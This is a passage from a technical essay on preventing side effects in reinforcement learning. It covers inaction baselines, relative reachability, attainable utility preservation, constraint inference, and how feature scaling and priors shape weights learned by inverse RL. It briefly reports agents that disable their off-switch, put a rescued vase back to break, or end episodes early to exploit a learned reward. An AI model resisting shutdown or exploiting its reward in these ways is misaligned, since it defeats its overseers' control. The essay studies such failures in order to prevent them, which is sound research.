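- Inaction from the start, meaning the state that would exist if the agent had never acted. Here the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, then put the vase back so that it would break, as it would have done without the agent.
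- Stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. This removed both incentives, since the agent pays for each change once, when it makes it. To catch delayed effects, the agent also has to simulate what follows.

Stepwise inaction can still fail to prevent side effects. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a robot that opens the front door to go shopping, where the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it, so it has no incentive to close the door.

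A baseline feature counts only the vases a person broke that would otherwise have survived, which leaves out the vases the cat broke. IRL can then fit a weight to that count. But any error in the predicted baseline carries over into the feature. If the learner wrongly predicts that a vase would have fallen anyway, it will treat the person who breaks that vase as having done no harm.

### What a Markov reward can express

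A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask which tasks such a reward can express. They count a task as expressed only if the reward ranks all policies in the same order as the task does. If the right policy only had to come out best, a suitable reward would exist for any deterministic policy that depends on the current state alone. Skalse and Abate argue that the full ranking matters because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy. The ranking also matters for maximum entropy IRL, which predicts how often the demonstrator takes each inferior route.

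Their first theorem concerns tasks with several objectives, each with its own reward. If a single reward can express the task, a weighted sum of the separate rewards can too. A single reward therefore can't express most tasks that put a limit on one objective. Suppose the robot should take as few steps as possible, provided it breaks a vase on at most one trip in a hundred. Only steps matter among policies that meet the limit, so the vase weight would have to be zero, but only vases matter among policies that exceed it, so the step weight would have to be zero. No pair of weights ranks both groups correctly, except in degenerate cases such as when every policy meets the limit.

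The second theorem concerns risk. Suppose a designer tries to make a robot cautious about rare, large losses by replacing the total reward with a curved function of it. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and the states and actions stay the same, no Markov reward can do this for all trajectories. The only order-preserving changes it can make to the total reward are rescaling and adding a constant. Adding information to the state can help in particular cases. For example, if the state includes the number of vases already broken, the reward can penalize breaking the second vase more than the first.

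The third theorem is about what an agent could do rather than what it does. "You should always be able to return to the start" is what Skalse and Abate call a modal task. In any one environment, a designer can list the states from which return is impossible and penalise them. But no single reward works in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. For example, closing a door may be harmless in a room where the robot has a key and irreversible in a room where it doesn't. A weight on "door closed" that IRL learned in the first room would be wrong in the second.

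### Penalising lost options

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation avoid this problem by calculating the penalty from the dynamics of the agent's environment, so neither needs a feature for broken vases. Both are based on the idea that most serious harms make something impossible that used to be possible.

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

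R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᵣ^N(x; y)]

where N(x; y) is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γᵣ = 1, this is just the highest achievable probability of ever reaching y. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline state s′ₜ:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

The agent receives its task reward minus β times this quantity.

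In the near room, suppose the robot can walk back to any position and only the breakage is permanent. Half of all states have an intact vase, and breaking it makes them all unreachable, so with γᵣ = 1 the loss is 1/2. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot incurs a penalty of β/2 once. The 4-step route is then worth −2 − β/2, which is worse than the detour when β is greater than 2. To match the person's penalty of −3, β would have to be 6. So the designer still has to choose β, just as they would choose a vase weight, although the same β applies to every irreversible change. IRL could fit β to demonstrations, but trips in the far room would provide as little information about β as they do about the vase weight.

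Krakovna and colleagues designed the measure to be sensitive to the size of a harm, unlike a simple test of whether the baseline is still reachable, which gives the same penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred. But each additional broken vase adds less to the measure than the one before. Breaking k vases removes a share 1 − 2⁻ᵏ of the states, which is 1/2 for one vase, 3/4 for two and 7/8 for three, and the tenth vase adds almost nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, possibly with weights learned from human feedback.

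Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total the agent could collect under auxiliary reward i if it took action a now and then pursued that reward as well as possible. With ∅ as the action of doing nothing, the agent's reward is

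R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The denominator keeps the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. Breaking a vase lowers what the agent could achieve under any auxiliary reward that favours intact vases.

The absolute value makes AUP penalise gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise, an agent about to be shut down could disable its off-switch without penalty, because staying on takes away none of its options. In five gridworlds, the full version of AUP achieved the best outcome every time, while relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed two, disabling the off-switch in one and putting the rescued vase back on the belt in the other. The standard setting used 30 random auxiliary rewards, but five were enough to avoid the side effect in a crate-pushing test.

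In 2020, Turner and colleagues tested AUP in much larger environments using SafeLife, a game in which an agent can disturb fragile patterns of cells. The single auxiliary reward came from a small neural network trained on random exploration. In the task where new cells appeared at random, the AUP agent earned 111 percent of the reward of an agent with no penalty and caused 39 percent as many side effects. In another task, AUP reduced side effects by only about a quarter. This is good evidence that a general penalty can prevent harms nobody listed, but the benefit varies a lot between tasks.

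### The objection that some changes are wanted

Both penalties measure how much an agent changes its environment, not whether the change is good. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant that is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The controller may choose a reaction that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of harmless oxygen. No value of the penalty weight fixes this, because a low weight permits the toxic reaction and a high one shuts the plant down. A penalty would also discourage the plant from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so for free.

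Krakovna and colleagues answer that the task reward can outweigh the penalty. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, and a large enough reward for the omelette will outweigh the penalty for breaking them, but the small gain from a shorter route won't make up for breaking a vase. This works for changes that the task requires, provided the designer gets the penalty weight right. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of useful weights may be narrow. A designer who starts with a high weight and lowers it in steps might go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that causes harm. In SafeLife, AUP agents stopped moving when the weight was too high.

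Another reply is to choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people value. Klassen and colleagues describe planning methods that count the goals a plan makes unreachable for others. In their example, a truck leaks oil that blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon, so the planner has the truck clean up a few squares. The state description has to include the oil, and someone has to supply the animals' possible goals. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a reason to ask a person before acting, instead of subtracting it from the reward. That seems the best use of these measures when the designer doesn't know which changes are welcome. All of these replies depend on human judgements about value, which the general penalties were meant to avoid.

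Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. Krakovna and colleagues note that a car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing. The crash would spill the driver's coffee anyway, so a comparison with inaction would not penalise the driver for spilling it.

### Inferring what is forbidden

If a demonstrator repeatedly passes up a more rewarding route, something on that route may be forbidden. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into an algorithm. They assume that the learner already knows the task reward R and has to find a set C of forbidden states, actions or features. A feature constraint forbids anything that gives the feature a nonzero value. When the environment has no randomness, the maximum entropy model becomes

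P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ avoids everything in C, and 0 otherwise

where Z(C) now sums over permitted trajectories only. Forbidding something that no demonstration contains leaves exp(R(ξ)) alone and makes Z(C) smaller, so every demonstration becomes more probable. The best single constraint is the one that removes the most probability under the current model without ruling out any demonstration. If it removes a share m, the average log-probability of a demonstration rises by −ln(1 − m).

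Suppose the person takes the 6-step detour on all ten trips in the near room, and the known reward is −0.5 per step. Without constraints, the model gives the 4-step route a probability of 71 percent and the detour 26 percent. Forbidding broken vases removes the 4-step route, which raises the detour's probability to 88 percent and the average log-probability of the ten trips by 1.22.

The algorithm adds constraints one at a time and stops when the improvement falls below a threshold. Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1 in their main experiments, so a constraint has to remove at least 9.5 percent of the remaining probability. In the far room, forbidding broken vases removes only 3.5 percent, so the algorithm leaves that constraint out. IRL gave broken vases a small weight for the same reason.

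The algorithm can also forbid the wrong thing. In the near room, forbidding the square where the vase stands explains the ten trips exactly as well as forbidding breakage, but it no longer protects the vase once the vase moves. In the far room, a person who follows the maximum entropy model with the true weights has a 39 percent chance of taking the 4-step route on all three trips. If that happens and squares are among the candidate constraints, the algorithm forbids a square on the harmless 6-step route and stops, leaving the vase unprotected.

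In Scobee and Sastry's experiments, the algorithm missed a real constraint and inferred some false ones. With 100 demonstrations in a 9-by-9 grid, it recovered most of the true constraints but missed a forbidden diagonal move that nobody would have wanted to make. They also learned a reward from people crossing an empty floor, then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. The algorithm detected the obstacle but also marked three squares outside it as forbidden.

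Later methods relaxed some of the assumptions. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extended the approach to environments with randomness. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) works without a known reward. It sorts the demonstrations into groups with different preferences, fits weights to each group by maximum entropy IRL, and looks for constraints that all groups share. On a 5-by-5 grid, its mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for McPherson and colleagues' method and 0.36 for *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which uses a neural network. Grouping the demonstrators probably contributed little to finding the constraints. Over 50 runs, the error was 0.023 with two groups and 0.027 with one, and this difference was small compared with the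 variation between runs. The method also forbade some harmless squares that neither type of demonstrator had visited.

Learning a constraint often requires examples of violations, which can be dangerous to collect. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use safe demonstrations instead. Their method learns a model of how the system moves, then uses it to generate trajectories near the demonstrations that would have earned more reward. It treats these as examples of what the demonstrator could not do, and trains a neural network to separate them from the demonstrations. The training objective also favours constraints under which the demonstrator could not have gained by a small change of course. In simulated robot control tasks, the method learned safer behaviour from less data than earlier methods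 that train on fixed datasets. It still needs demonstrations in which the demonstrator gave up reward to satisfy the constraint. The 4-step route in the near room would count as evidence against breaking the vase, but the far room provides no such evidence because the person already takes the most rewarding route.

### When to prefer a constraint

A constraint is safer than a weight when no gain on the task would justify the harm. A robot with a vase weight of −3 breaks the vase whenever that saves more than six steps, while a robot with a constraint never breaks it knowingly. A large enough penalty has the same effect in any particular room, but the size required depends on the room. A weight below −1 is enough in the near room, whereas a detour of 20 extra steps would need a weight below −10. A constraint therefore seems better for injuries to people, even if the demonstrations would also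 fit a moderate penalty.

The constraint may well be too strict for a vase. Ten detours in the near room show only that the person would walk two extra steps to save the vase, but the constraint would make a robot walk any number. If every route to the door breaks something, a robot under the constraint can't reach the door. Krakovna and colleagues similarly point out that a rule against making the starting state unreachable forbids breaking eggs for an omelette, even when someone wants one.

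Scobee and Sastry's method also requires every demonstration to respect the constraint. A person who follows the maximum entropy model with a vase weight of −3 breaks the vase on about 11 percent of trips in the near room, and has about a one in three chance of completing ten trips without an accident. A single accident rules out the constraint but only moves a fitted weight closer to zero, so weights suit harms that careful people sometimes cause by mistake.

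Finally, a learned constraint may not transfer to a different robot. A demonstrator avoids both the accident and any state from which the accident is inevitable, and those states depend on how the demonstrator moves. A heavy robot that needs two metres to stop has to stay farther from the vase than a light one. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) proposes learning a constraint from each of several systems and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid, which should more closely match the accident states themselves.

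## Setting the scale, zero point and redundancy of features

A designer who gives vase breakage a weight instead of forbidding it still has to choose the feature's value when a vase breaks. When one of a household's ten vases breaks, the value is 1 if the feature counts broken vases, 0.1 if it measures the fraction broken, and perhaps 10 if it measures the replacement cost in dollars. This choice makes no difference to some methods of fitting the weights, but with many common ones it can determine whether the robot protects the vase.

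### Linear changes under maximum likelihood

Suppose the designer replaces the feature totals φ(ξ) of every trajectory with Mφ(ξ), where M is an invertible matrix. M can rescale the features or mix them, as when "steps" and "broken vases" become their sum and their difference. For any weights w on the old features, let w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw be the weights on the new ones. Then

w′·Mφ(ξ) = w·M⁻¹Mφ(ξ) = w·φ(ξ)

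If a broken vase counts as 10 instead of 1, dividing the feature's weight by 10 leaves every trajectory's reward unchanged, and therefore its probability under the maximum entropy model. Pure maximum likelihood thus recovers the same reward in both encodings, with the same penalty per broken vase.

This is reassuring when the demonstrations determine the reward. In the far room they don't, and the vase weight falls without limit under any encoding unless something stops it, such as a prior, a limit on the size of the weights, or a decision to stop fitting. All of these can depend on the scale of the features.

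### How a prior depends on the scale

Let c be the number recorded for a broken vase and b its weight, so that the penalty per harm is B = cb. The ten far-room trips, the fixed step weight and the Gaussian prior on b (mean 0, variance 1) are the same as before. The model expects 10c·p(B) units of the vase feature and the learner observes none. The gradient is therefore −10c·p(B) from the data and −b from the prior, which gives b = −10c·p(B), or

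B = −10c²·p(B)

The three encodings lead to these results:

| Number recorded for a broken vase | Fitted weight | Penalty per harm | Robot's route in the near room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | −0.035 | −0.0035 | 4 steps (vase breaks) |
| 1 | −0.27 | −0.27 | 4 steps (vase breaks) |
| 10 | −0.26 | −2.6 | 6-step detour |

Every row uses the same demonstrations and the same prior on the weight. The last two fitted weights are almost equal, although one penalty is ten times the other, so a fitted weight means little without the unit of its feature.

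With n trips the equation becomes B = −nc²·p(B), so n and c affect B only through nc². Recording a broken vase as 10 instead of 1 has the same effect on the penalty as observing 1,000 trips without a breakage instead of ten. The robot takes the two-step detour once the penalty exceeds 1, which requires nc² to be about 76. A designer could reach that value by observing 76 trips, or by observing ten and recording the vase as anything above 2.75.

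L1 regularisation, which subtracts the sum of the absolute weights from the log-probability of the demonstrations, is even more sensitive to scale. At strength 1, a weight stays at exactly zero unless the slope of the log-probability there is steeper than 1. With the vase recorded as 1, the slope at b = 0 has size 10 × 0.035 = 0.35, so the fitted weight is zero. With the vase recorded as 10, the slope has size 3.5. Fitting then continues until 100·p(B) = 1, which happens at a vase penalty of about 1.3, and the robot takes the detour. Using L1 to discard irrelevant features would therefore discard the vase feature if it were recorded as 1 but not if it were recorded as 10.

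*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) is a recent example of work that uses a unit prior. It allows different demonstrators to have different weights, and draws those weights from a distribution built around a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 for every feature. A unit Gaussian on the new weights w′ is a Gaussian with covariance MᵀM on the old ones, which matches a unit Gaussian on the old weights only if M is a rotation or a reflection. L1 regularisation stays the same under even fewer changes, namely reordering the features and flipping their signs.

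### Standardising a rare harm

Statisticians usually deal with arbitrary units by dividing each feature by its standard deviation. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, studied what this does to features that only take the values 0 and 1. Their subject is ordinary regression, but the mechanism carries over. In ridge regression, the counterpart of a Gaussian prior, with uncorrelated features, no noise and no scaling, the estimated coefficient is

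β·nv / (nv + λ)

where β is the true coefficient, n the number of observations, λ the strength of the regularisation, and v = q(1 − q) the variance of a feature that equals 1 in a share q of the observations. With n = 100 and λ = 1, a feature that equals 1 half the time keeps 96 percent of its coefficient. One that equals 1 in a single observation out of 100 keeps only half.

L1 regularisation can remove such a feature altogether. In one simulation, with 500 observations and 1,000 features, Larsson and Wallin gave 20 features a true coefficient of 1. The most unbalanced of them had the same value in 99 percent of observations, and without scaling its estimate was consistently zero. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation for ridge, or by its variance for L1, corrects the bias but makes the estimates noisier. No such scaling works when a method combines ridge and L1, so Larsson and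 Wallin instead adjust the regularisation strength for each feature.

Standardising fails in the far room because no trip in the demonstrations breaks a vase, so the standard deviation of the number of broken vases is zero and can't be used as a divisor. The learner could instead use the standard deviation under the model with b = 0. Under that model, a trip breaks the vase with probability 0.035, so the standard deviation is 0.18 and a broken vase counts as 5.4. The penalty is then about 1.8, which is large enough to make the detour worthwhile.

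That result is better, but only because the rule gives rarer harms a wider prior. In the near room, the same rule would record a broken vase as 2.2, because someone indifferent to vases would break one on most trips. The prior penalty for a vase therefore depends on where it stands. A designer may well want to be cautious about rare harms, but should then put that caution into the prior deliberately.

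### Recording the same harm twice

Feature lists often contain near-duplicates, such as "vase broken" and "fragile object damaged" in a room where the vase is the only fragile object. Suppose two identical features both record the broken vase as 1, and each has its own unit Gaussian prior. As with the vase and the rug, the data determine only the sum of the two weights. The Gaussian prior favours an equal split, since for a given sum this has the smallest sum of squares. Each weight then satisfies b = −10p(B), and since B = 2b,

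B = −20p(B)

The penalty rises from 0.27 to about 0.45, as if the person had made 20 trips instead of ten. With k copies the factor is 10k, and eight copies are enough to make the robot take the detour. A designer who lists one harm under several headings widens its prior, perhaps without noticing. Giving each copy a variance of 1/k returns the variance of the sum to 1 and the penalty to 0.27.

L1 regularisation behaves differently, because it depends only on the sum of the two weights when they have the same sign. Two copies recorded as 1 still get a total weight of zero. Two copies recorded as 10 still give a total penalty of 1.3, but any split of that penalty between the copies fits equally well, including putting it all on one. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) reports the general result for regression that strictly convex regularisation gives related features similar coefficients,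 while L1 does not. *A Component Lasso* (2013) cites a proof that the elastic net, which combines L1 and L2 regularisation, gives identical features equal coefficients.

As with the rug, the split starts to matter in a room where the two features differ.

### Norm limits and margins

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm has no prior, but it limits the weight vector to length 1 and stops when the demonstrator's margin over the policies found so far falls to a tolerance ε. Both the limit and the stopping rule depend on the feature scale. Neu and Szepesvári (2007) argued in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* that the algorithm's guarantee therefore assumes the designer knows the correct scales. In their example, the learner's policy falls short of the demonstrator's by ε on one feature and matches it on another. If the first feature's scale is much larger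 in the true reward than in the learner's features, the learner can perform arbitrarily worse than the demonstrator.

In the near room, this can lead to a broken vase. Suppose the person always takes the 6-step detour, ε is 0.1, and the learner starts with either the 4-step or the 10-step route. After one round it has collected both. As in the teaching risk example, mixing them two to one matches the person's average of 6 steps and breaks 0.67 vases per trip. If a broken vase is recorded as 1, the margin is about 0.66, so the algorithm continues and finds the detour. If it is recorded as 0.1, the margin is 0.067, which is below ε, so the algorithm stops and returns a mixture that breaks the vase on two trips in three.

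A tolerance measured in reward units has the same weakness. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) points out that multiplying the reward by a small enough constant makes any policy ε-optimal, and that the scale of the true reward is unknown at the start of IRL.

### Step sizes and natural gradients

Even maximum likelihood can lose its invariance in practice, because a computer approaches the maximum in steps. Suppose the learner starts at b = 0 in the far room and takes one plain gradient step of size 0.1, with no prior. The weight moves by c × 0.035 and the penalty by c² × 0.035, so the three encodings give penalties of 0.00035, 0.035 and 3.5. The far room has no finite maximum, so the penalty also depends on when the designer stops the learner.

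Neu and Szepesvári address this with the natural gradient. A natural gradient step goes in the direction that reduces the error fastest per unit of change in the policy, rather than per unit of change in the weights, as a plain gradient step does. With a single feature, the natural gradient is the plain gradient divided by a quantity proportional to c². The step in the weight is then proportional to 1/c, so the step in the penalty no longer depends on c. For infinitesimal steps, the path through the space of policies is the same under any smooth, invertible change of parameters.

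They tested this in 10-by-10 gridworlds with five randomly constructed features, usually with ten demonstrations of 100 steps each. Their algorithm adjusts the reward weights to minimise the squared difference between the demonstrator's policy and the policy that the reward produces. They ran it with natural gradients, with plain gradients, and with RPROP, a method that adapts its step sizes, and compared these with Abbeel and Ng's maximum margin algorithm. In one condition they multiplied the features by a random invertible matrix. In another they added random noise of up to half of each feature's maximum, after which the features could no longer express the true reward exactly. The mean errors were:

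| Features | Natural gradient | RPROP | Plain gradient | Maximum margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.0051 | 0.0130 | 0.0011 | 0.0473 |
| Linearly transformed | 0 | 0.0110 | 0.0256 | 0.0702 |
| Perturbed by noise | 0.0163 | 0.0197 | 0.1377 | 0.2473 |

Plain gradients did best on the original features, but their error rose more than twentyfold after the linear change. The change slowed them down, though they still converged eventually. Natural gradients and RPROP were barely affected. It is less clear from these averages whether the change hurt the maximum margin algorithm, because its error rose by much less than 0.15, the standard deviation of its error on the original features.

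All of these errors measure behaviour in the gridworld where the demonstrations took place. Natural gradients stop the features' units from affecting the path of the fit, but they don't add evidence that the demonstrations lack. In the far room, a learner using them would still increase the vase penalty until the designer stopped it.

### Moving the zero point

Adding a constant to a feature is safer than rescaling it, provided the constant applies to whole trajectories. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, infer what a designer wants from the reward function that the designer wrote, and one of their approximations uses maximum entropy IRL. They prove that constant shifts of the features leave the posterior over weights unchanged. For IRL, suppose that φ(ξ) becomes φ(ξ) + φ₀ for every trajectory. The probability of a trajectory is then

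exp(w·φ(ξ) + w·φ₀) / Σ exp(w·φ(ξ′) + w·φ₀) = e^(w·φ₀) exp(w·φ(ξ)) / (e^(w·φ₀) Z(w))

The factor e^(w·φ₀) cancels. Each weight vector gives the demonstrations the same probability as before, so the posterior is the same under any prior, including a unit Gaussian. If five vases were already broken when the person came in, it makes no difference whether the feature counts from zero or from five. (The zero point does matter to a robot that plans for the worst plausible weights.)

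Features computed at each step are another matter. Adding φ₀ to the features of every step adds Tφ₀ to the total for a route of T steps, and the factors cancel only if all routes have the same length. Suppose the designer gives each step a 1 if nothing breaks and a 0 if the vase breaks. This looks like a harmless reversal of the original feature. Over a whole trip, however, it counts safe steps, which equal the number of steps minus the number of broken vases. The person's reward, written in terms of steps and safe steps, is

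−0.5 × steps − 3 × broken vases = −3.5 × steps + 3 × safe steps

If the learner can adjust both weights, the new encoding is an invertible linear change, and maximum likelihood gives the same reward as before. But the vase example holds the step weight at −0.5, so the learner can't make the compensating change to −3.5. With a unit Gaussian prior on the weight of a safe step, the result depends on how the ten far-room trips divide between the two harmless routes, which had no effect in the original encoding. Six short trips and four 6-step trips give a penalty of about 0.06 for breaking the vase, while seven short trips and three 6-step trips give a *reward* of about 0.07 for breaking it.

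The same problem affects planning. Arora and Doshi state that affine transformations of the reward, which rescale it and add a constant, don't change the optimal policy. With a positive scale factor, this is true for a process that never ends, but not for trips that end at different times. If we add 1 to the reward of every step in the near room, the three routes total −1, 3 and 5 under the person's own reward function, and the longest route becomes the best.

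The theory of reward shaping explains the difference. It concerns added rewards of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state. Over a trajectory of length T, the discounted sum of these rewards is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because the other terms cancel. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual condition for ignoring the γᵀΦ(s_T) term when episodes end, which is that Φ must be zero in every terminal state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that adding a constant c to every reward amounts to setting Φ to c/(γ − 1) everywhere. Φ is then not zero in terminal states, so the shift can change the best policy.

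Learned rewards have caused this failure in practice. According to *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for reward and imitation learning, many implementations of imitation learning wrongly assign terminal states a value of zero. An agent then ends episodes early if the learned reward is negative elsewhere and prolongs them if it is positive. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared positive, negative and mixed-sign rewards in a method that derives the reward from a classifier trained to tell demonstrations from the agent's own behaviour. With positive rewards, the agent failed in every environment and its episodes always ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In a task with several possible endings, they led to shorter episodes but a lower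 success rate than mixed-sign rewards.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) offers one way to fix this, which is to continue each episode in an absorbing state after it ends. An extra feature marks that state, and the learner fits a reward for it. In the vase example, one could extend every trip to ten steps by letting the person stand at the door. Shifting the reward by a constant at all ten steps would then change every route's total by the same amount.

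### Mismatched and surplus features in recent tests

Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, tested several kinds of faulty feature list in a simulated building with eight temperature zones. One agent, the leader, sets the insulation and airflow. A second agent, the follower, runs the heating and cooling, and the leader uses IRL to estimate the follower's reward from its behaviour. With the correct features, the leader's return was −129.6, where higher is better. A leader that ignored how its choices would change the follower's behaviour got −153.2. The faulty lists gave these results:

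- Leaving out interactions between zones that the true reward contained gave returns between −129.5 and −128.4.
- Adding two surplus features with a true weight of zero gave −131.8, and adding five gave −130.9.
- Fixing the weights of the three features that varied least at 1, when the true values were 8, 3 and 8, gave −129.9.
- Fixing the three largest weights at their *correct* values, so that the learner could no longer adjust them, gave −141.4.

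These returns measure how well the leader did, not whether it recovered the follower's weights. The third result is the most relevant to side effects, because two of the weights were too small by a factor of eight and the return hardly changed. A feature that represents a harm the demonstrator rarely comes near also varies little, so a good return in a similar test would give almost no information about its weight.

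Kusaka and colleagues attribute this robustness to a step that discards combinations of features whose variance falls below a threshold. The step makes the estimates much more stable, but its result depends on units too. In the far room, a person who follows the maximum entropy model with the true weights breaks the vase on about 0.2 percent of trips. If we treat the choice of route as one decision, the variance of the vase feature is about 0.002 when a broken vase counts as 1, and about 0.18 when it counts as 10. The threshold of 0.01 used in the eight-zone building would therefore discard the far room's evidence about the vase if a broken vase counts as 1, but keep it if a broken vase counts as 10.

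### Choosing scales and priors

No encoding is neutral, and a prior that seems neutral can also favor some policies over others. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, examined a common prior that gives equal weight to all reward functions with values between −1 and 1. They prove that in some environments it makes one policy more likely than another to be the demonstrator's best. The unit Gaussian prior on the vase weight has a similar bias. If a broken vase counts as 1, the prior implies a 16 percent chance, before any demonstrations, that the vase is worth a two-step detour. The chance is 46 percent if a broken vase counts as 10, and practically zero if it counts as 0.1.

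Lazzati and Metelli instead limit how much policies and actions can be worth, which gives the relevant policies equal prior weight in the demonstrator's environment, though they note that the weights may not stay equal in a new one. The average reward under their prior also favours repeating the demonstrated actions, and a robot that repeated the person's usual far-room route in the near room would walk into the vase. Their approach is meant for designers with no other information. A designer who writes a feature for broken vases already knows that breaking them is bad, and the prior should include that knowledge.

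The following procedure does so:

1. Record each harm as a count over the whole trajectory, with zero meaning that it didn't happen. If a feature has to be computed at each step, include the number of steps as a separate feature with an adjustable weight, or extend all trajectories to the same length.
2. State the prior as a penalty per harm, in a unit that people can judge. For the vase, this could be the number of extra steps the person would walk to save it. This ratio also stays the same when a more consistent demonstrator makes all the fitted weights larger.
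3. Convert the prior to the encoding. If the penalty has mean m and standard deviation σ, and the harm is recorded as c, the weight has mean m/c and standard deviation σ/c. For a general change of features M, a covariance Σ on the old weights becomes (M⁻¹)ᵀΣM⁻¹ on the new ones. With L1, multiply the strength for each feature by the size of c.
4. Merge exact duplicates, or place the prior on the sum of their weights.
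5. Before fitting, draw penalties from the prior and plan with them in the rooms where the robot will work. If almost none of the draws protects the vase, the prior has nearly settled the question before the learner sees any data.

Suppose the designer expects that the person would walk about four extra steps to save the vase, with a standard deviation of four steps. At 0.5 per step, this gives the penalty weight B a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 2. About 69 percent of draws from this prior make the robot take the detour in the near room. After the ten far-room trips, the most probable value satisfies

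−10p(B) − (B + 2)/4 = 0

which gives B ≈ −2.17. The answer is the same whether a broken vase counts as 0.1, 1 or 10, and the robot takes the detour. But the demonstrations moved the penalty by only 0.17, and the other 2 came from the designer. Refitting with a different unit is a quick way to check that the conversion was right, since the penalty per harm should not move.

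## Choosing demonstrations that can determine the weights

Recording more trips in the far room would add evidence about the vase weight only slowly. Recording the person in a different room adds it much faster, and a designer can work out which room to use before recording anyone.

### Which combinations of weights the demonstrations can fix

Suppose the environment has no randomness and every trajectory starts in the same state. Changing the weights from w to w + v does not change the maximum entropy model's probabilities if v·φ(ξ) is the same for every available trajectory ξ, because the common factor exp(v·φ(ξ)) cancels when the probabilities are normalized. The demonstrations then have the same probability under both w and w + v, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish the two sets of weights. Such a v is an invisible direction. A combination of weights is identifiable if adding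 an invisible direction to the weights never changes its value.

The vase on the rug is an example, since adding 1 to the vase weight and subtracting 1 from the rug weight changes nothing. A less obvious one appears if we close the 10-step route in the near room. The person can then walk 4 steps and break the vase, or walk 6 steps and leave it intact. With a step weight of a and a vase weight of b, the log-odds of breaking the vase are

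(4a + b) − 6a = b − 2a

The true weights, a = −0.5 and b = −3, give b − 2a = −2, but so do a = −1 and b = −4. A second room, where the detour takes 10 steps instead of 6, determines b − 6a, which is 0 under the true weights. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 4a = −2, so a = −0.5 and b = −3.

The far room's three routes have 4, 6 and 10 steps, and only the 10-step route breaks the vase. No nonzero change to the two weights adds the same amount to the rewards of all three routes, so the room has no invisible direction. The vase weight is therefore identifiable from enough trips by a maximum entropy demonstrator, but each trip provides little information about it.

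### The information in ten trips

In the gradient for the vase weight, the observed number of broken vases doesn't depend on b, so the curvature of the log-likelihood comes entirely from the expected number. For one trip, differentiating the probability of a breakage gives

dp(b)/db = p(b)(1 − p(b))

which is the variance of the vase feature across the trajectories the model expects. Statisticians call this curvature the information about b. With several weights, it becomes the covariance matrix of the features, and the invisible directions are those with zero variance.

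At a vase weight of zero, the model predicts a breakage on 3.5 percent of far-room trips and 71 percent of near-room trips. Ten trips therefore provide about 0.34 units of information in the far room and 2.1 in the near room. A Gaussian prior with variance 1 contributes 1 unit, so it outweighs the demonstrations in the far room but not in the near room. The relative difference between the rooms is larger at the true weight of −3, where ten trips provide 0.018 units in the far room and 0.95 in the near room.

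If the person avoids the vase on nine of ten near-room trips, the maximum likelihood weight is −0.873 + ln(1/9), or about −3.07, with a standard error of about 1.05. If the person avoids it on all ten, the maximum likelihood weight goes to minus infinity, so the prior determines the size of the estimate. A Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gives −2.16, while a standard deviation of 10 gives −6.0. The robot takes the two-step detour with either weight, but the two weights would lead it to behave very differently in a room with a ten-step detour.

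These figures assume that the learner already knows the step weight. If it has to estimate both, the information left for the vase weight is

I_bb − I_ab² / I_aa

where I_bb and I_aa are the information about the vase weight and the step weight, and I_ab is the covariance term. In the near room this reduces 2.1 units to 0.58, because the trips that break the vase are also the shortest ones. Ten further trips in the same room without a vase would raise it to 1.3, although nobody could break anything on them.

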